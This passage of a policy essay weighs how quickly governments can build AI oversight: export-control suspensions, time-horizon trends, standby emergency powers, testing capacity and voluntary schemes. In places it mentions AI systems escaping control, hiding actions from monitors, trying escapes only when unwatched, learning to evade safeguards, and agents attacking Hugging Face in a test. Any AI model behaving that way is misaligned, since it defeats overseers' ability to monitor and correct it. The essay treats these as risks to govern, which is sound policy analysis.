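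The fastest case involved Anthropic, a frontier developer. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The letter ordered the company to deny two models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, and ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) had reported the shutdown by shortly after midnight.

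The Commerce Department needed no new law for this. Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds: a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and a regulation that lets the department tell a company by letter that it needs a licence for particular exports. The second route avoids much of the usual procedure. S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, said such letters don't require formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. He also said the department's AI testing centre assesses the risks of frontier models, so the government had some technical staff in place.

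The order had the faults of a rushed decision. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, and warns that companies with the models built into their software could lose service even if all their staff were American. The order may also have been unlawful. Harvard Law Review notes that it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when a foreigner sends a prompt to a model and gets a reply. Although the government could stop a model in an evening, it didn't yet have an orderly way of deciding which models to stop. At the end of June, according to Mayer Brown, a developer was still working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

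In most of these cases, officials had money available and mostly used existing powers and agencies. A visible crisis (or in June, a specific fear) also kept people from objecting as they normally would have. The tasks were simple to describe, and sending out money or switching off a product takes less judgement than deciding whether a new model is safe.

A crisis can speed up treaties too. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by late October a convention requiring countries to warn each other of nuclear accidents was in force. The IAEA already existed and could host the talks, and a duty to send a warning is a light burden. Chesterman cites the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as an example of swift action. Countries signed it in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. It required more of countries than the nuclear convention did, but only a few companies made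 the chemicals concerned, and they could develop substitutes. A treaty that capped AI development would require the leading powers to give up something they value much more.

Chesterman thinks that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, and cites the two world wars that preceded the League of Nations and the United Nations. If he is right, the timing argument becomes more worrying, because the crisis that persuades governments to start building an institution could be the one it was supposed to prevent.

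### How long the decisive stage might last

The second premise has no direct evidence because nobody has lived through such a transition. The best substitute is the measured pace of AI progress. METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimates a "time horizon" for each model, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

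METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates are a little slower: the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives 4.2 months, using tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly four months.

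The IAEA took 44 months to build. If the length of task that AI systems can handle doubles every four months, it would double 11 times in that period, a 2,048-fold increase. A system that can handle a 16-hour task today would then be able to handle one of about 33,000 hours, or roughly 16 years of one person's work. If the doubling time went back to seven months, there would be only 6.3 doublings, and the task would take about 1,250 hours, or seven months of work. Either way, by the time an AI agency that took as long to build opened, AI systems would be very different from those its designers knew.

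That calculation shouldn't be taken as a forecast. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its set of tasks contains too few long ones. Most of the tasks involve software, and a system that succeeds half the time may be useless for work where failure has serious consequences. The trend could also slow if developers run short of chips, power or money. A longer time horizon also doesn't by itself change society.

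According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI first treated a model as having "High" cyber capability in February 2026 and named its first "Critical" model in September. That seven-month gap is shorter than the time between the signing of Illinois's audit law and the first audit.

The economy has changed more slowly than AI models have improved. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Extra code still has to pass through testing, management and customers. Similar bottlenecks could stretch a transition over many years, giving governments more time. These bottlenecks would give less protection against a cyberattack or a pathogen, since an attacker doesn't need the rest of the economy to adapt.

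The second premise looks most plausible if AI takes over the work of improving AI. Anthropic said in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If such systems sped up the development of their successors, the most important advances could come within months of each other. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has studied the economics of AI training, instead expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

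Forecasts of when general AI will arrive differ by nearly two decades. In July 2026, the forecast on the site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 among experts, assuming that such AI arrives this century. The two groups answered different questions, and the institute's definition is demanding. The institute also thinks recent test results suggest that its typical expert underestimates progress.

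A state that began in December 2026 and took as long as the EU did would be ready in March 2032. That is seven months before Metaculus's date and 18 years before the experts' median, but too late if AI automates its own research by 2028, as some people expect. A project that started at the same time and took as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention would finish around the end of 2043.

These forecasts are about when a capability will arrive, whereas the second premise is about how long the decisive stage will last, for which there is much less evidence. But the premise is only that the stage *may* last months. Someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance of this still has a good reason to want treaties and release bans started early, because late ones could be worthless. The case for building a dividend quickly is weaker.

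### Are private bodies really faster?

Several private bodies have started quickly. American nuclear operators founded their inspection institute about nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, who had begun work by November. The companies that signed the White House Accord gave themselves about three months to hire auditors.

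Other private institutions took as long as public ones. HTTP/2 took two and a half years to go from first draft to published standard. American chemical companies took about four years after Bhopal to adopt Responsible Care, and the market for cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature. The comparison also makes private bodies look faster than they are, because a company usually announces a project after months of private planning, whereas a bill is public from its first draft.

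Private bodies may be fast partly because they have no power to enforce anything. Nobody needs to fight a rule they can ignore, so the body writing it can skip most of the negotiation. The UK institute is public, but it fits the pattern because it also relies on consent. The June order fits to some extent too, because although it was enforceable, Congress had already done the slow part in 2018.

The slow part seems to be creating a new power over people who don't want to obey it, whoever then uses that power. A dozen hand-picked cases can't prove this, and it doesn't explain why cyber insurance took so long. But if it is roughly right, speed is a poor reason to give a private body a function that has to bind unwilling people. The private body would be ready sooner because it lacked the power to bind them.

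### Public functions in private hands

The last step of the timing argument is that others will fill the gap if states are late. The economist Samuel Hammond described how this might happen in the Foundation for American Innovation's essay series *AI and Leviathan* (2023). He later co-wrote the paper on the narrow corridor between despotic and absent states.

Hammond argues that governments regulate many things centrally because the costs of bargaining, finding information and monitoring people make private arrangements too expensive. AI lowers those costs. Companies adopt it faster than agencies do and face fewer legal limits. If AI made lie detectors almost perfect, the US Constitution would still protect a suspect from having to testify against himself, but an employer could quietly analyse a recording of an employee's face. Hammond infers that liberal governments will become weaker relative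 to the rest of society.

His small-scale example is taxis. Cities used to license them and control their quality, until Uber and Lyft replaced much of that with driver ratings and phone tracking. He writes that in markets like New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to 10% in five years.

Hammond then extrapolates what would happen if the US government barely changed. He calls this informed speculation, meant for planning. In the early 2030s, regulators can't keep track of the economy, tax audits collapse and people take their disputes to private AI judges because the courts are overwhelmed. Later in the decade, neighbourhoods buy their own drones and surveillance systems. By the 2040s, private infrastructure companies decide who may deploy an AI system, and richer people live in secure private cities.

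The mechanism is believable, but the taxi example supports it less well than he suggests. New York's taxi commission still licenses Uber's drivers, and in 2018, about seven years after Uber arrived, the city capped the number of new vehicles and set minimum pay. The government acted late, and private companies ran much of the market in the meantime, but it then took back some control. That delay was acceptable for taxis because seven bad years did little permanent harm. The June order is also evidence against a fading state, at least so far, since one letter was enough to make a leading developer withdraw its best models.

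AI could also speed up governments. Hammond himself says they should adopt AI tools, in a Foundation for American Innovation essay that cites a study of the US federal bureaucracy from 1817 to 1905. The economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso found that the bureaucracy grew as railways and the telegraph reached new areas, because politicians could now monitor distant officials. A technology that makes monitoring easier can strengthen the state as well as its rivals.

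In *Leviathan meets the singularity*, Weiss and Lindop (2025) argue that governments should use AI to redesign public services instead of only making existing ones cheaper. They admit that public bodies have mostly adopted technology out of necessity. The pandemic, for example, sped up the use of Britain's health service app and moved its courts towards electronic files. This is evidence that governments can change quickly, though again it took a crisis.

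Faster paperwork would remove only part of the delay. If drafting and analysis took up a third of the EU's 63 months, and AI made that work ten times faster, the build time would fall to about 44 months. The rest of the time went on bargaining between governments, waiting for votes and giving companies notice, which AI can't shorten unless people agree to let it. AI might even lengthen the bargaining if lobbyists used it to produce objections faster than officials could answer them.

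Private bodies also can't fill every gap that slow governments leave. They could probably take over more of a government's inspections, but no company can make a treaty for the United States and China if the two countries don't agree on one in time.

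## Preparing state institutions in advance

A government that can't build an institution in a few months can do part of the work years ahead. It can hire and train people before they have any rules to enforce, or pass a law that takes effect only when a specified event occurs. It can use powers it already has. It can also let a private scheme work out the details and write that scheme into law later.

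### Building capacity before writing rules

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments mostly avoid restricting AI developers for now, but spend heavily on becoming able to regulate them well. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock work at the Institute for Law & AI, known as LawAI. (The paper on the narrow corridor is by a different Bullock.) Their case rests on four assumptions:

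1. Transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, might arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it.
3. A technology that powerful, with military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

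The second assumption explains the preference for building capacity over writing detailed rules. For example, Congress passed a law on home taping in 1992 that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. A team that can test AI models, by contrast, would be useful however the technology develops.

The measures include protection for whistleblowers, secure channels for sharing information, government testing of models, better security for model weights, and faster hiring at higher pay. These should place little burden on developers, though some other safety measures do slow innovation, according to LawAI's announcement of the essay *Radical Optionality* (2026). Under a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed, for example, about five companies would each have emailed the government once every few months.

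Reports can mislead, though. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the FRONTIER Act, points out that developers would report fewer escapes whether models stopped trying or learned to try only when nobody was watching. So a government needs people who can test models as well as read reports.

NASA is a good precedent for building capacity first. It opened on 1 October 1958, less than a year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Congress had to write a new law, but NASA could open quickly because it took over an aeronautics agency that dated from 1915 and had about 8,000 employees.

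The nearest American equivalent in AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests models with their developers' consent. Watney estimates in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* that a CAISI able to carry out President Trump's AI plan would cost about $84 million a year. A draft bill in June 2026 would have established the office in law and given it $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

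Suppose the country has a 5% chance of needing the office in any given year. At $84 million a year, the office pays for itself if it prevents about $1.7 billion of damage in a year when the country needs it. The office seems worth funding, since one large cyberattack could cost more than that.

Winter and Bullock go much further and say governments should be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount. That doesn't follow from their assumptions, because a small chance of an enormous benefit justifies more spending only while the extra money still improves the odds. It may stop improving them once governments have hired all the available experts.

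Capacity also decays when it goes unused. American law already lets departments train a reserve of outside executives for defence emergencies. But according to a LawAI memorandum, no units are active, and people have considered the programme something of a failure since the Cold War because of underfunding and mismanagement. An AI reserve would need regular work, such as helping to test each new frontier model.

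Another objection is that officials who can regulate will find reasons to do it. Winter and Bullock rely on elected politicians to restrain them. Bullock (2026) admits he can't promise that nobody will abuse new powers, but suggests that companies might prefer a competent regulator if the public suddenly demands regulation. A testing office poses little danger because it can't shut anyone down, but for the same reason it avoids only part of the delay. Congress would still have to create the power to stop a dangerous model, and giving officials power over unwilling people seems to be the slow part.

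### A law that waits for its trigger

A legislature can debate a power before anyone urgently needs it and enact it as standby authority, which takes effect only under a stated condition. In a crisis, officials then only have to show that the condition holds. In 2004, after the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress created the emergency power that regulators later used to authorize Covid-19 vaccines.

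If no such power exists, a legislature may not pass a law quickly after a crisis. Two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which is still a bill, would create an emergency power over AI models.

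| Part | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A present or impending risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The model must help with a weapon, attack or commit a serious crime without human oversight, or escape control |
| Power | Suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use |
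| Decision-maker | The Commerce Secretary, who must consult an under secretary for AI security but can overrule that official |
| Expiry | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final order, which the Secretary can renew after a new written finding |

Suppose tests on 1 March show that an unreleased model is about to break out of its developer's systems and could disable hospitals. The Secretary issues a provisional order that day, without warning the developer first if there is no time. The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing. If it requests one that day, the Secretary has until 10 April to decide. The provisional order lapses on 15 April unless a final order replaces it. A final order issued on 15 April would last until 14 July.

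Courts generally could not review the provisional order until the final one replaced it. One official could therefore stop a model for about six weeks without a judge's approval. That might be barely enough time to fix the model, but it would be a long delay for a company whose rivals were still working.

The trigger may also miss some dangers. The attack on Hugging Face probably did too little damage to meet it, although officials could have treated the attack as evidence of a larger risk. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model might fall below that threshold, which officials could raise but not lower.

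The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a rival bill, covers AI systems developed with over $100 million of computing, but would have officials update its definitions every year. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after incidents such as a model unintentionally killing at least ten people or hiding its actions from a monitoring system.

The rival bill's trigger has a different gap. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The Hugging Face attack began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the attack that its sponsors cited when they introduced it. The text may predate the news, since a draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role.

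Legislators could catch gaps like this by checking a proposed trigger against past incidents. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* adds that someone should test the shutdown procedure before an emergency. Legislators also need to check the penalties. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that defied a shutdown order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day. That is a tenth to a fifth of OpenAI's daily revenue in 2026, as reported by news outlets. A court order would probably deter companies more.

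### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

Governments can keep using emergency powers long after the original crisis, or use them for other purposes. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a US national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it for more than four decades. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution.

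The FRONTIER Act could lead to the same result because it sets no limit on how often the Secretary may renew a final order. Shutdown orders under the AI Kill Switch Act would have no expiry date.

An official could also use an emergency power to punish a company. Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their proposals partly because of a dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic. They think the government appeared to be abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish the company for taking lawful positions in a contract negotiation. They admit that a government might need to take the same actions in a real emergency. As one safeguard, they suggest banning officials from using AI systems that would carry out illegal orders.

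An expiry date does little if the person who issued the order can renew it, so who decides on renewals probably matters more. Giving the under secretary a veto would not help much, because the Secretary appoints the under secretary. A judge would be more independent, and could tell whether the Secretary had any evidence even without understanding the model. Court review needn't slow the first response. American law lets the attorney general start emergency surveillance of suspected foreign agents immediately, but the surveillance must stop within seven days unless a court approves it. Congress could put the same limit on provisional AI orders, and require its own vote to keep any model suspended for longer than six months.

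### Powers already on the books

A government that uses an existing law doesn't have to wait for the legislature. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect safety information from developers of powerful models, relying on the Defense Production Act of 1950. LawAI's memorandum, written while that order was in force, says that by 29 January 2024, three months later, the department was requiring reports. The government's June 2026 order against two Anthropic models, issued under export control law, took effect within hours.

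The memorandum examines a long list of such laws. The table shows three of the more promising powers.

| Existing power | What it could do | Legal limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Make companies report on their models and chips | Officials have mostly used it for one-off surveys of an industry |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Direct scarce chips to companies that meet safety conditions | Nobody has used the power to allocate materials since the Cold War, and its scope is uncertain |
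| Export controls | Require licences to send chips, software or model weights abroad | They generally don't cover software that anyone can already download |

LawAI concludes that these laws could not support a complete licensing system for frontier AI, and officials who tried to build one from them might lose in court. Critics of Biden's order said that the Defense Production Act was for increasing production, not restricting it. LawAI found this argument dubious, but thought it unusual to use the Act to demand continuing reports in peacetime. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency makes decisions of vast economic and political significance. Using the Defense Production Act, which dates from 1950, to license all frontier models would invite a challenge under that ruling.

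A later president can also undo what an earlier one did. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, about a year after the reports began, and the government abandoned its plan for a permanent reporting rule. Congress also has to keep renewing the Defense Production Act.

These powers are therefore most useful for keeping a dangerous situation from getting worse while legislators write a proper law. Using an old law in a new way can also show legislators what existing law lacks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports that the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited the use of export controls against Anthropic's models and want the government to have a clear process for shutting down rogue models. Until a new law passes, government lawyers can draft orders and decide in advance which ones they could defend in court.

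### Voluntary schemes that become law

A private body can try out rules that a legislature later makes compulsory. The National Fire Protection Association published a code for building exits in 1927, and public officials relied on it increasingly after a fire at the Cocoanut Grove nightclub in Boston killed 492 people in 1942. The code gave them ready-made rules about doors and exits, but much of it was advice to designers that no inspector could enforce. The association had to rewrite it, and finished in 1966. People who write voluntary AI standards could avoid that delay by saying exactly what a company must do and how someone can check.

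AI law has already followed this path. Anthropic published a policy for managing catastrophic risks in September 2023, and other frontier developers published similar ones. Winter and Bullock note that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act essentially require such documents. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a little over two years after Anthropic's policy. The voluntary policies probably made SB 53 easier to pass, because leading developers already did much of what it required. But a law based on current practice may require little more than companies already do.

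The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress's court* suggests a similar route for federal law. Congress would set the principles and leave the technical details to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose risk management framework is voluntary. This could save years of drafting, though Congress would still have to pass a law.

However, voluntary schemes may make a law less likely to pass. In experiments published in 2019, the political scientists Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz found that fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made American voters, activists and government officials less interested in strict government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. The White House Accord may also weaken support for a law, since most of the leading American developers have signed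 it.

So far, the Accord does not seem to have ended demand for AI laws. Its signatories accepted that legislation might follow. In November, Representative Lori Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act that would let states keep stricter rules, and Representative Ted Lieu called for Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before its term ends. But that demand may not produce a law, and two months is too short to judge the Accord's effect.

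A legislature could reduce this risk by combining a voluntary scheme with standby authority. For example, it could pass a law that makes outside audits compulsory if any large frontier developer has not published one by a certain date. Companies would then have a reason to make the voluntary scheme work, and the public would not have to start a new campaign if it failed.

### Watney's objection to one decisive moment

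Watney expects institutions to make a long series of decisions about transformative AI, often badly, as the facts change. He thinks it is a mistake to picture its arrival as a single moment, because people then look for a single solution, such as a treaty or a landmark law. Two or three years ago, for example, AI safety researchers generally wanted models to learn from texts about alignment. Many now worry that models learn from those texts how to evade safeguards, so a law that had required the practice would now look unwise.

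He takes his title from the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in 1955 whether humanity could survive its own technology. Von Neumann rejected grand plans such as abolishing war and put his hope in "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". Over the following decades, governments created the IAEA, signed test ban treaties and set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow.

The improvements Watney proposes include more expert staff for Congress, an independent body to investigate AI accidents, and engineers with security clearances who can move between companies and government. He also wants an observatory that would spend heavily on computing to find out how dangerous the strongest models could be. Some of these bodies could start outside government and join it later. Each would be useful even without the others.

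Watney does expect sudden political change when a crisis lets legislators pass in weeks what they had ignored for years. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act and created the Department of Homeland Security. He therefore wants detailed proposals ready before the next crisis, with enough support in both parties that a new administration doesn't scrap the results. Watney runs public policy at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and wrote the essay partly to recruit people for this work.

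A government can make the small improvements Watney recommends and also enact a few standby powers for dangers that leave no second chance. Watney is right that a single master plan would probably be wrong, but he accepts that some moments may call for decisive action. Institutions can correct their mistakes only if they survive them. Watney notes that at least twice in the nuclear age, everything depended on the judgement of one Soviet officer. If either officer had chosen differently, no later decision could have repaired the damage.

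### Preparing for treaties and payments

The table compares the four kinds of preparation. Its entries are rough judgements.

| Preparation | Time it could save | Cost if AI progress is slow | Risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity before rules | A year or more of hiring and learning | About $84 million a year for a strong US testing office, much of it wasted | Low, because testers can't shut anyone down |
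| Standby authority | Most of the time a legislature takes, often years | Little money, but an unnecessary power stays in law | High, unless a court or legislature can end an order |
| Existing powers | All of the legislature's time, but only for tasks the law already covers | Almost nothing | High, because officials may stretch old laws |
| Voluntary schemes that become law | Years of designing rules, but not the vote | Companies' costs of taking part | Low for officials, but companies may write lenient rules |

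None of these preparations can make another country agree to a treaty, but they can shorten the work that follows an agreement. Capacity probably helps most. Marsh wants the United States to start a register of advanced chips now, because there will be more chips to find later and China is making more of its own. He suggests using section 705 of the Defense Production Act to find the chips that are in the United States.

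He also proposes developing equipment that would let a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. Companies would find it easier to accept a treaty that let them keep running approved models than one that switched their chips off. Installing and checking the equipment would take a few thousand trained people, whom a government could not recruit in a week.

Standby authority could also help with a treaty. Congress could pass a limit on American training runs that takes effect only when China accepts the same limit and inspectors can check both countries. This would show China that American companies would have to comply. Existing powers are faster to use but less reliable. A president can make a political commitment without the Senate, as Barack Obama did in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, but Donald Trump abandoned that deal in 2018. Voluntary schemes can contribute tests and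 equipment, but they can't bind a country.

Standby authority suits domestic payments better than treaties, because no foreign government has to agree and officials can correct a payment made too early. Since 1970 American law has provided extra weeks of unemployment benefit when a state's unemployment rises far enough. One of the triggers requires the rate among insured workers to be at least 5% and at least 120% of its average in the same period of the previous two years. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment stayed high but stopped rising, so some states were about to lose the extra benefits under the second condition while many people still had no work. In 2010 Congress temporarily let states look back three years instead of two. A dividend that started when wages fell below a certain share of national income would also need rules to keep it from stopping while wages were still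 low.

The state also needs the capacity to make payments. In *The Case for Public AI Infrastructure*, an early 2024 Hyperdimensional essay, Dean Ball criticised early AI rules but wanted the government to build public systems for payments and identity checks. Existing powers help less with payments, because the US Constitution doesn't let officials spend money that Congress has not approved. Company foundations can test ways of paying people, but they cannot tax anyone to fund a national dividend. The government could start by collecting the details of people who received their pandemic payments late, since it would need those details to pay any dividend.
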